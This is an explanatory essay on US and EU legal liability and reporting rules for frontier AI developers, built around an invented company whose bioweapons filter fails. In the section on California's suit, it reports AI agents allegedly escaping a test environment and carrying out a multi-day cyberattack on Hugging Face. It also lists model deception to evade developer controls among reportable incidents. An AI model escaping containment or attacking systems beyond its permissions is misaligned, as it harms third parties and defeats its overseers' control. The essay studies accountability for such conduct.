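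Suppose that keeping a model running creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $1 billion. The same decision is also expected to cause $50 million of smaller harms, for which victims can collect compensation. If courts spread the $1 billion across those smaller cases, they would add $20 of punitive damages to every dollar of compensation. Someone who won $5 million after a botched attack would receive another $100 million. The company would then expect to pay for the full risk, including the catastrophe, for which no award could be collected.

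Weil would award these damages even without malice or recklessness, which would change the law in most states. The constitutional problem is more serious. Damages of twenty times the compensation are well above what *State Farm* normally allows, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Supreme Court forbade juries to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil's supporters could point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the Court upheld a very high ratio partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage than it did. But *TXO* concerned potential harm to the company suing, while Weil's damages mostly reflect danger to other people.

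A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the $100 million award could shrink to $1 million. Regulators face the same uncertainty when they set safety rules, but they don't award the resulting sum to one injured person. Some dangers may also produce no smaller cases, because a model that helps only the most skilled attackers might injure nobody until it contributes to a disaster.

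### Should the law make suits easier or harder?

Strict liability for dangerous AI could help victims by making a developer pay for harm no matter how careful it had been. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares this to the rule for someone who keeps a tiger. Courts have sometimes applied strict liability even when a stranger's crime caused the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up stored explosives in Alaska, and the state's supreme court held the companies responsible for storing them strictly liable for the damage.

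Supporters of strict liability argue that developers should bear the cost of accidents because they know most about their models and profit from them. Kahn's article raises the objections that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push developers into their customers' businesses. The objection about open-source AI is strong, because a developer would have to pay for harm done with copies it no longer controls.

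Strict liability would change less for the company in the invented case than this debate suggests. The memo already makes the company's carelessness fairly easy to prove, and the families would still have to show that the model made a difference to the attack. The rule would matter far more to victims if the company had tested its model reasonably and never discovered the problem.

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court. A developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous product, including when someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. That would settle whether a chatbot is a product and make it harder for the company to avoid liability by pointing to the attacker's crime. For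 a failure to warn, the claimant must prove that the developer knew or should have known of the risk when the product "left the developer's control". The company might argue that this happened at launch, while the families would argue that a hosted model never leaves its developer's control, or that each answer leaves it separately. The bill hasn't become law, but if enacted it would apply to any suit filed afterward, even over earlier conduct.

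The SAFE AI Act's liability rule applies to unintended actions a model takes against third parties. It clearly covers a model that breaks into a hospital's computers on its own, but it probably does not cover one that answers an attacker's question, because the attacker, not the model, acts against the victims.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people from a weapon of mass destruction. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that such an approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Illinois has not enacted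 the bill.

The company in the invented case probably couldn't use this shield, because its executives knowingly left a danger in place and because 40 deaths with no other serious injuries would be too few to qualify. A company that was only negligent could use the shield if the attack harmed enough people. It might therefore have to compensate the families of 40 victims but owe nothing if the same mistake killed 100.

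*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a better case for limiting liability, because developers would have to earn the protection. They could choose to be reviewed by private bodies that the government licensed and oversaw. Those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies could compete, and they could adapt their standards as the technology changed, which Ball thinks a single government regulator would do too slowly. The protection wouldn't extend to other laws, such as consumer protection law.

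An attack by a user is the kind of misuse Ball has in mind, so a company that was still certified on day 30 might owe the victims' families nothing. That would be fair to the families only if the company lost its protection when it ignored a finding like the one in the memo. But certifiers could at least require a working filter before anyone was hurt, whereas a damages suit can be brought only afterward.

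## What can attorneys general and prosecutors do under general law?

A damages suit needs a victim willing to bring it. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI over the July 2026 cyberattack, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same attack under two laws that long predate AI.

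Attorneys general rely on older laws partly because the new ones cover little. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents". MIT Technology Review found that governments can't use these laws to demand information about anything short of a catastrophe, so they must use investigative powers from other laws or go to court.

### Public nuisance and unfair business practices

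A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with a right everyone shares, such as public health or safety. The government can ask a court to make whoever is responsible stop it or pay to clean it up, sometimes before anyone gets hurt. In *Cheatham v. Shearon* (1851), Tennessee's highest court treated a gunpowder store in a crowded part of Nashville as a nuisance because it might explode.

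States have had mixed success using nuisance law against manufacturers. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for home interiors when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Rhode Island lost a similar case in 2008 because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of lawful products.

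The argument about control would help the developer of an open-weight model, but not the company in the invented case, which hosts its model.

States also have consumer protection laws that forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation without showing that any customer lost money. The total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 misleading marketing communications about pelvic mesh implants. Since 2024 the attorney general has also been able to make a company surrender the profits it earned by breaking this law.

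The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar federal law. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts have debated several options for AI hacks, including FTC rules. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation, and the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021) made it harder for the agency to recover profits.

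### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance law. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The case involves a cyberattack by experimental models, not help with a mass-casualty attack.

According to the California Attorney General, hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some protections when it experiments with its models. The state alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

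Bonta wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties, change its practices under a court order, and give up any profits from the conduct, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Those profits may be hard to identify, because OpenAI wasn't selling the experimental models.

OpenAI replied that Bonta appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards since the attack, published technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state disputes that OpenAI engaged constructively, saying the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

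Arguing that other labs have the same problem is a weak defense to the nuisance claim, because several companies can each create a nuisance. The argument might be a stronger defense to the deception claim if OpenAI had told the public how often its agents escaped. The court has not yet ruled on any of these arguments.

Some legal scholars object to this use of nuisance law. Donald Gifford argued in *Impersonating the Legislature* (2008) that suits like those over lead paint let attorneys general set rules for whole industries, which is a job for elected legislators. The objection has some force in California, where the legislature passed SB 53 only a year before the suit and chose modest fines. But the legislature could hardly have written detailed rules in 2025 for a kind of attack nobody had yet seen.

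### California's claims in the invented case

The nuisance claim would transfer most easily to the invented company. A model that gives dangerous help to anyone who asks resembles the gunpowder store in Nashville, and the memo that executives read on day 3 would make knowledge easier to prove than it is in California's present case. The state would have difficulty proving the danger, because the company could argue that nobody was ever close to building a weapon, whereas California can point to a real attack on Hugging Face.

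A court order would also do little unless the attorney general learned of the broken filter before the company repaired it on day 40. If the attorney general learned of it on day 10, a court could order the company to block biology queries.

The deception claim would depend on what the company had told its customers. Suppose it had emailed 200,000 Californian customers on day 10, assuring them that its biology safeguards were working. If a court counted each email as a violation, the penalty could reach $500 million. In the invented case the company said nothing, so the state would probably have to argue that keeping the model running was itself unfair. If each of the 37 days after executives read the memo counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $92,500.

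Having to surrender its profits could cost the company far more. The state could ask for all $555 million it earned in those 37 days. The company would reply that it needed to block only biology queries, so its wrongful gain was what it saved by not blocking them. If blocking them would have cost $1 million a day, that gain was $37 million.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Boone reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm to children and dangerous advice, when California filed its case. Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, and its suit goes further than earlier government actions by also naming the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

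In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT how many people he would have to kill to become notorious. Minutes before he killed two people and injured six, ChatGPT allegedly told him how to operate his handgun. Uthmeier also says that the suspect in the 2026 killings of two University of South Florida students got advice from ChatGPT on disposing of bodies.

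Much of the complaint concerns other matters, such as children's privacy and advertising that presents ChatGPT as safe and reliable. Uthmeier brings ten claims, including public nuisance, deceptive practices, negligence and defective design. He wants damages, court orders against the alleged practices, and up to $10,000 for each willful violation of Florida's consumer protection law. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state doesn't need to prove actual knowledge.

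Uthmeier's evidence of what OpenAI knew seems weaker than the memo in the hypothetical case. He alleges that OpenAI ignored its own scientists' warnings and that Altman pushed through the release of an earlier model, GPT-4o, without enough safety review. Those claims concern general carelessness, not a finding that ChatGPT could help someone carry out an attack.

In response to the suit, OpenAI said it keeps training ChatGPT to recognize acute distress, calm dangerous conversations and direct people to real help (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). It has also argued in a widow's private suit over the same shooting that the First Amendment protects it (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), and it could make the same argument against Florida.

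The case is still at an early stage. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). His office had earlier widened its investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

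### When a company commits a crime

Prosecutors can charge a company as well as its employees. Since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held companies responsible for crimes that employees commit as part of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Executives who leave a dangerous model running to protect revenue meet both conditions. Many states also require that a senior manager took part in the crime or recklessly tolerated it. In those states, a case against the invented company would probably cover only the period after day 3.

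In many states, prosecutors could consider a charge of recklessly endangering other people's lives, which is a crime even if nobody is hurt. The memo would be strong evidence that executives knew of the risk. The company would argue that it endangered nobody, because no attacker was using the model. California has no general crime of this kind, so whether the conduct is a crime could depend on the state.

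If an attack killed people, prosecutors could consider manslaughter charges. In 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its poorly maintained power line started a wildfire in California. Convictions can be harder to win at trial. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in 1978 when their Pinto caught fire after being hit by another vehicle. Because of when the relevant law took effect, the trial focused on whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or fix the cars in the 41 days before the crash. Ford said it was already recalling the cars as fast as it could, and the jury acquitted the company.

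The company in the invented case would have more trouble with that defense. Ford had to reach more than a million owners, while an AI company can restrict a hosted model within hours. But prosecutors would still have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the model's help contributed to the deaths.

Criminal fines can be small. Ford risked at most $30,000, and PG&E paid about $3.5 million for 84 deaths. Federal law allows larger fines, up to twice what a convicted company gained from the crime. For the $555 million earned after day 3, the maximum would be $1.11 billion, but prosecutors would first have to find a federal crime that covered the conduct.

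### Aiding and abetting

Uthmeier writes that OpenAI's carelessness led to mass shooters being "aided and abetted". Aiding and abetting would be difficult to prove in a criminal case. The Supreme Court held in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that to be guilty of aiding a federal crime, a person must intend to help it happen and know about it in advance. A company that knows its model could help some unknown attacker doesn't know about any particular crime.

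A federal law against teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction has a similar limit. It applies only if the teacher wants the information to contribute to a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one.

The company's legal position would be much worse if its staff knew that a particular user was planning an attack and kept serving him. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeals court cleared the owner of a telephone answering service who knew that some customers were prostitutes. But the court suggested that knowingly supplying someone who is committing a serious felony might be enough to show intent.

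### Individual executives

To convict an executive of a crime the company committed, prosecutors normally have to show that the executive took part in it and had the necessary knowledge or intent. In the invented case, the executives who read the memo and decided to keep the model running would be easier to prosecute than a chief executive who never saw the memo.

Under some public health laws, the government can convict an executive without proving that they intended any wrong. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem and failed to. Courts have applied this rule mainly to food and drugs, and no frontier AI law in force extends it to AI executives.

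Prison terms for executives after deadly accidents are rare. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, Don Blankenship, who ran the coal company Massey Energy, spent a year in prison for an earlier conspiracy to break mine safety rules. The jury acquitted him of the more serious charges, which involved misleading investors and regulators. Florida's suit against Altman is civil, so he could owe money if the state wins but couldn't go to prison.

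### Two proposals for new crimes

In September 2026, Uthmeier proposed making companies criminally liable when their AI products help someone commit a crime. The law would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes the product, including those with "practical control" over its design, training or safety settings, according to CBS News. A convicted company could have to pay fines, compensate victims, accept a court-appointed monitor, and possibly suspend business in Florida.

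A monitor could do more than a fine to prevent a second failure, because an outsider would check that the company's filters worked. Suspending the company's business would be a severe penalty and would also hurt innocent customers. The law professor John Coffee objected similarly to very large corporate fines in 1981, arguing that shareholders, workers and consumers bear much of the cost.

As described so far, the proposal doesn't make clear what a company would have to know to be convicted. If a chatbot's involvement in a crime were enough, a company that had tested carefully could face the same conviction as one that ignored a warning. Uthmeier's office had not written the bill when he announced it, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Florida's next regular legislative session begins in March 2027.

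The second proposal, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking.

That law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to. By mid-October, no prosecutor had charged OpenAI over its agents' attacks (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). Some legal experts think any criminal case would face an extremely high burden, because there is no evidence that the companies designed their models to hack other networks (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

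The bill, introduced around October 1, was still at an early stage. Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill, like the others pending, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It wouldn't apply to the company in the invented case, whose model answers questions about biological weapons without breaking into anyone's computer.

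## What happens if the company hides the danger?

Attorneys general and prosecutors can use the safety memo only if they learn about it, and the company in the invented case told nobody. As of December 2026, its silence probably doesn't break any US reporting rule. The state AI laws require companies to report incidents, and a model that could help with a weapon but hasn't hurt anyone generally doesn't count as an incident. The company would face more legal risk if it had lied or had sold shares to the public. In some other industries, staying silent about a deadly danger is a crime.

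### Who must be told, and how fast

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with or theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

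Only the last of these can be reportable before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't cover a model that helps a user make a weapon. A shorter, 24-hour deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but again only after an incident has occurred. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law leaves it to employees, not companies, to disclose a catastrophic danger that hasn't yet caused harm.

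The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions but sets a normal deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours can begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal finding. Illinois has the same 72-hour rule, according to Levi and colleagues.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident counts as serious only if it led to harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, including 10 days after a developer learns that its model was involved in a death. The code also goes further than the act by requiring signatories to update their safety reports to the Commission's AI Office if they have reasonable grounds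 to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds. A failed bioweapons filter would seem to qualify. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code.

The federal bill that comes closest to punishing concealment is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House in June. A developer would have to report model capabilities that could materially help someone develop, acquire or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon. The report would be due within seven days of when the developer knew or reasonably believed that its model had such a capability, or sooner if the risk was imminent or ongoing. The developer would have to report even if nobody had been hurt, and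 even if it found the capability during testing.

| Law or bill | Who must be told | Normal deadline | Is finding dangerous weapons help enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Probably not |
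| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No, but the code of practice requires an updated safety report |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce Department | 72 hours | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | 15 days | Probably not |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department | 7 days | Yes |

*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident in the July FRONTIER Act don't require any harm to have occurred. Help with weapons falls under the fourth kind, which does require harm. The bill would also have the Commerce Department set up a confidential channel for large developers to report catastrophic risks. Developers would have to use it regularly to report risks from their internal use of their models, but the U.S. House text doesn't clearly require them to report a new danger in a model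 the public uses.

Under Moran's bill, developers might file a report for every new model, because many frontier models can already help with weapons when their filters are off. A report about a failed filter could then get lost among routine ones. The bill partly addresses this by requiring supplemental reports when important new information appears. It also covers near misses, where serious harm was likely and only luck prevented it.

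Even a well-drafted duty may take years to become enforceable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" with those in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies had to report.

### The invented case, day by day

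The company owes no report under any US AI law in force when its safety staff discover the failed filter on day 0. It still owes none when executives read the memo on day 3, or on day 15, when California's deadline would have expired if the failure had counted as an incident. If the company has signed the EU code, it should be updating its safety report during these weeks.

Under Moran's bill, the staff's finding on day 0 would probably be enough to establish a reasonable belief, so the report would be due on day 7. The maximum fine is $2 million a day for a continuing violation. By day 40 the company would be 33 days late and could owe $66 million.

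If the company repaired the filter on day 40, any fine for running a dangerous model would end, but the company would still have to report the failure. If the government learned of the failure on day 365, the company would be 358 days late and could owe $716 million, more than the $600 million it earned before the repair. A company that had kept quiet would therefore still have a reason to report after the repair.

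Suppose an attacker uses the model on day 30 and kills 40 people. The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines start only when the company learns of its model's role, which might be weeks later, when police examine the attacker's computer. The wording of SB 53 also doesn't settle whether the attack was a critical safety incident. The company could argue that it still wasn't one, because a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. California could answer that the threshold describes the risk, not the result, and that the weapon might easily have killed more.

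### Lies and half-truths

SB 53 and RAISE both ban misleading statements but allow a statement made in good faith if it was reasonable at the time. A false assurance in an email to a customer would break these state laws but not the July FRONTIER Act's ban, which covers only a developer's published reports on new or modified models.

A company's old statements could become misleading. Suppose its website had said since launch that filters block help with biological weapons, which was true until the filter failed. A state could argue that the company misled people by leaving the page up after day 3. The company would reply that it made the statement months earlier and believed it at the time. The state seems to have the better argument if customers were still relying on the page, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company must correct a statement that has become false.

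Lying to the federal government is a crime, punishable in most cases by up to five years in prison. If a Commerce Department official asked on day 10 whether the biology filters worked and an executive who had read the memo said yes, prosecutors could charge the executive without proving that the model had helped anyone.

### Employees who report the danger

The safety staff could tell California's attorney general about the filter on day 0, and the company couldn't lawfully punish them for it. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Other employees are protected only if they report a violation of the law, and the company may not have committed one.

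SB 53 generally doesn't protect contractors and outside testers, although AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous capabilities. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. An employee can also sue, and the law makes this easier than usual. Once the employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

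SB 53 also requires large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every three months. In the invented case, they might not see a report until long after day 40. The Institute for Law & AI says a report to the government might not lead to action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company hasn't broken the law.

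The final RAISE Act leaves out whistleblower protection, according to MultiState, though New York's general employment law protects workers who report a serious danger to public health or safety. Illinois included confidential reporting channels and protection from retaliation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A US Senate bill that Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers nationally, including contractors, when they report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

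SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers a reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. The US car safety regulator has a similar program, and in 2021 it awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and Kia were slow to recall faulty engines.

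A reward like this would do little under SB 53, where 30% of the maximum fine for one violation is $300,000. Few researchers would risk a career in a small industry for that. With a fine of $716 million, the reward could be about $72 million to $215 million. Such sums might tempt an employee to wait for the fine to grow, so a reward program for AI should pay more for early reports.

### What the company owes its investors

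AI developers that sell shares to the public, such as Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have no general duty to tell investors every piece of bad news as it happens. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence isn't fraud under the SEC's main antifraud rule, though telling investors half the truth can be.

A case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, closely resembles the invented one. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators, and the company kept quiet. Alphabet then told investors in its next quarterly reports that the risks it had previously described had not materially changed. Google said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data, but a federal appeals court allowed the investors' lawsuit to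 proceed in 2021. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

A listed AI company would be in much the same position if it warned investors that its safeguards "could fail" when its executives knew that one already had. The investors would have to show that the failure was important to them. They could point out that it might have led the government to take the model offline.

The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. If its registration statement leaves out an important fact it had to disclose, buyers can recover losses from the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Hiding the memo during a share offering could cost the company far more than any fine under SB 53. But these laws do nothing for people the model put in danger.

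### Laws that punish silence itself

The invented company's conduct resembles an existing crime in California. Penal Code section 387 requires a company or manager who actually knows of a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice to tell the right government agency and warn affected employees within 15 days, or immediately if there is an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. An individual who knowingly fails to do so can get up to three years in prison, and a company can be fined up to $1 million.

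Several of its definitions fit AI well. Products include intangible goods and services, so a chatbot doesn't have to be a physical object to qualify. A manager can be someone with authority over testing, which might include the head of the safety team. Actual knowledge means having information that would convince a reasonable person in the manager's position, so an executive couldn't avoid liability by refusing to believe the memo.

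But the danger must fall under the authority of an agency on the statute's list, which includes regulators of food, cars, workplaces and nuclear power. None of them clearly regulates frontier AI. The state would also have to show that foreseeable use of the model created a substantial probability of death or great bodily harm, which is difficult when an attack is unlikely but could kill thousands. The legislature could fix the first problem by adding the Office of Emergency Services to the list and giving it authority over these dangers, but fixing the second would require a new definition of the danger.

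The federal Consumer Product Safety Act requires faster reporting. Companies must report "immediately" when they have information reasonably suggesting that a consumer product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The product safety commission's regulations define "immediately" as within 24 hours, although a company that is unsure can usually take up to 10 working days to investigate. The commission normally assumes that such information reaches the chief executive within five days, so under a similar rule it would hardly matter that the executives in the invented case read the memo on day 3.

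In 2021 Gree, a Chinese appliance maker, became the first company to be criminally prosecuted under the act. According to the Justice Department, Gree knew that its dehumidifiers could catch fire but didn't report it for months. Gree agreed to pay $91 million, and its US subsidiary pleaded guilty. A jury later convicted two executives of the American business, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, of failing to report, and in 2025 a judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison.

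### General Motors, Toyota and Takata

Carmakers must report a safety defect to the US car safety regulator within five working days of identifying it. The Justice Department's settlements with General Motors and Toyota, and Takata's guilty plea, describe how the companies hid defects instead.

| Company | How long it knew | What it hid | What it paid in the criminal case | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
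| General Motors | About 20 months, from spring 2012 to February 2014 | An ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags | $900 million | None charged |
| Toyota | At least four months in 2009 and 2010 for sticking pedals | Accelerator pedals that could stick, and other models with floor mats that could trap the pedal | $1.2 billion | None charged |
| Takata | About 15 years, from 2000 | Test results showing that airbag inflators could fail or burst | $1 billion, of which $25 million was a fine and the rest was for victims and carmakers | Three executives indicted but not tried in the US |

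A compensation fund that General Motors set up accepted claims for 124 deaths. Toyota assured the public that a recall over floor mats had fixed the cause of unintended acceleration, although it knew of other problems. When its engineers planned to redesign the pedal, the company canceled the change in the United States so that the regulator wouldn't find out about the defect.

Prosecutors based these cases largely on deception. All three involved wire fraud charges, and General Motors also faced a charge of concealing facts from the government. When the General Motors settlement was announced, Preet Bharara, the federal prosecutor in charge, said no federal criminal law let him charge individual employees for selling a car with a deadly defect. Chu and Loh went to trial under a law that makes it a crime not to report. A similar law for AI companies would make it easier to prosecute executives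 who kept quiet but didn't lie.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

A faulty car leaves evidence outside the company, such as crashes, repair bills and complaints, and a regulator or a victim's lawyer can eventually find the pattern. General Motors' ignition switch defect became public partly because an engineer hired by a dead woman's family took switches apart and discovered that the company had changed the part without changing its number. But a dangerous AI capability may cause no injuries until the first catastrophe, so if the company keeps its test results secret, outsiders may have nothing to investigate.

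Engineers can also estimate how often a car defect will harm people, while the harm from a weapon made with a model's help depends on whether a capable attacker uses the model. An AI company could honestly disagree with its own staff about whether the danger was serious enough to report. This is a good reason to require a report based on reasonable belief, as Moran's bill does, rather than proof.

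Toyota's customers could respond to a warning by removing their floor mats, but the public can do little about a broken bioweapons filter, so a prompt confidential report to the government matters more. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its contractor filters about four months after the gap ended. SB 53 set no deadline for telling the state unless a reportable incident had occurred.

Takata's case is the most useful comparison for AI companies because its deception began with test results. Its employees knew from about 2000 that some airbag inflators had failed tests, and they gave carmakers false data so that Takata could keep selling the inflators. Prosecutors could treat this as fraud because the carmakers were paying for parts they believed had passed. An AI company that gave a business customer false results from a biological weapons test could face a similar charge even if no attack followed.

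### When the danger is one user

A company may also learn that a particular person seems to be planning violence. The Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026 made this a public controversy. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, after the user spent several days describing scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. The company banned the account, and later said the activity hadn't met its standard for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. After the shooting, it found that the attacker had opened a second account.

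According to this account, OpenAI knew of a worrying user, but nothing in the account shows that the company knew of a planned school attack. The employees who wanted to call the police may have been right about the risk without knowing when or where anything would happen. The families' lawsuits could reveal what the employees read and why their managers disagreed.

The AI laws discussed above would not have required a report, because the known deaths and injuries fell below their threshold and the attack didn't involve the types of weapon they cover. US law lets companies give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't generally require it. Canadian privacy law also allowed disclosure in an emergency. In the EU, hosting services must notify the authorities when they learn something that makes them suspect a crime threatening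 someone's life, though it's debatable whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa later that month. The company then promised a direct line to the Canadian police and loosened its standard for reporting users, so that it could report someone who hadn't mentioned a target, method or date. It said it would have reported the attacker's first account under the new rules. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold above which AI companies would have to report threats.

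The main objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about anger, violent fantasies and suicidal thoughts that they might not tell anyone else, and novelists ask about murder. OpenAI said it had weighed the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a young person and their family. Some people would stop seeking help if they thought a company might report them.

False alarms could also be very common. Suppose a million users write about violence in a year and 100 of them are planning an attack. A screening system that catches 90 of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would send the police roughly 10,000 reports about harmless people along with the 90 useful ones. Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes, but only by reading more private conversations.

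A company that could be fined heavily for missing a threat but not for making a false report would tend to report too many people. A narrower law could require a report only when a trained reviewer had concluded that someone was probably planning serious violence, and could limit what information the company handed over. This objection barely applies to reporting the failed filter in the invented case, because the company could describe the failure to a regulator without naming any users.

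## How large must a fine be to change the company's decision?

A company that cares only about profit will keep a dangerous model running if it expects to earn more by doing so than it will lose in fines. The economics of punishment starts from the same assumption about lawbreakers in general. Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) that people break the law when they expect to benefit more from it than from other uses of their time and money.

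Call the company's gain from leaving the model running G, the fine F, and the probability that the company ends up paying it p. If the company leaves the model running, it gains G and can expect to pay p × F on average. If it restricts the model, it gains nothing and pays nothing. The fine therefore deters the company only if

p × F > G

The fine has to be larger than the company's gain, G, divided by the probability that it will have to pay, p. If the company has a one in four chance of having to pay, the fine must be more than four times the gain.

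This condition assumes that the company is indifferent to risk and considers no penalty except the fine. A company that also worries about lawsuits or bad publicity might restrict the model even if the fine is smaller than the condition requires. But an executive whose bonus depends on this year's sales may ignore a fine that shareholders will pay later.

### The fines in the invented case

In the invented case, G is the $600 million the company earned in the 40 days before it fixed the filter. California can fine the company up to $1 million for one violation, an amount it earns in about an hour and a half. Even if a court counted each day as a separate violation, the $40 million fine would be far below the gain. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly revenue, or $1.2 billion, could outweigh the gain, but only if the company thinks it has more than a 50% chance of paying in full.

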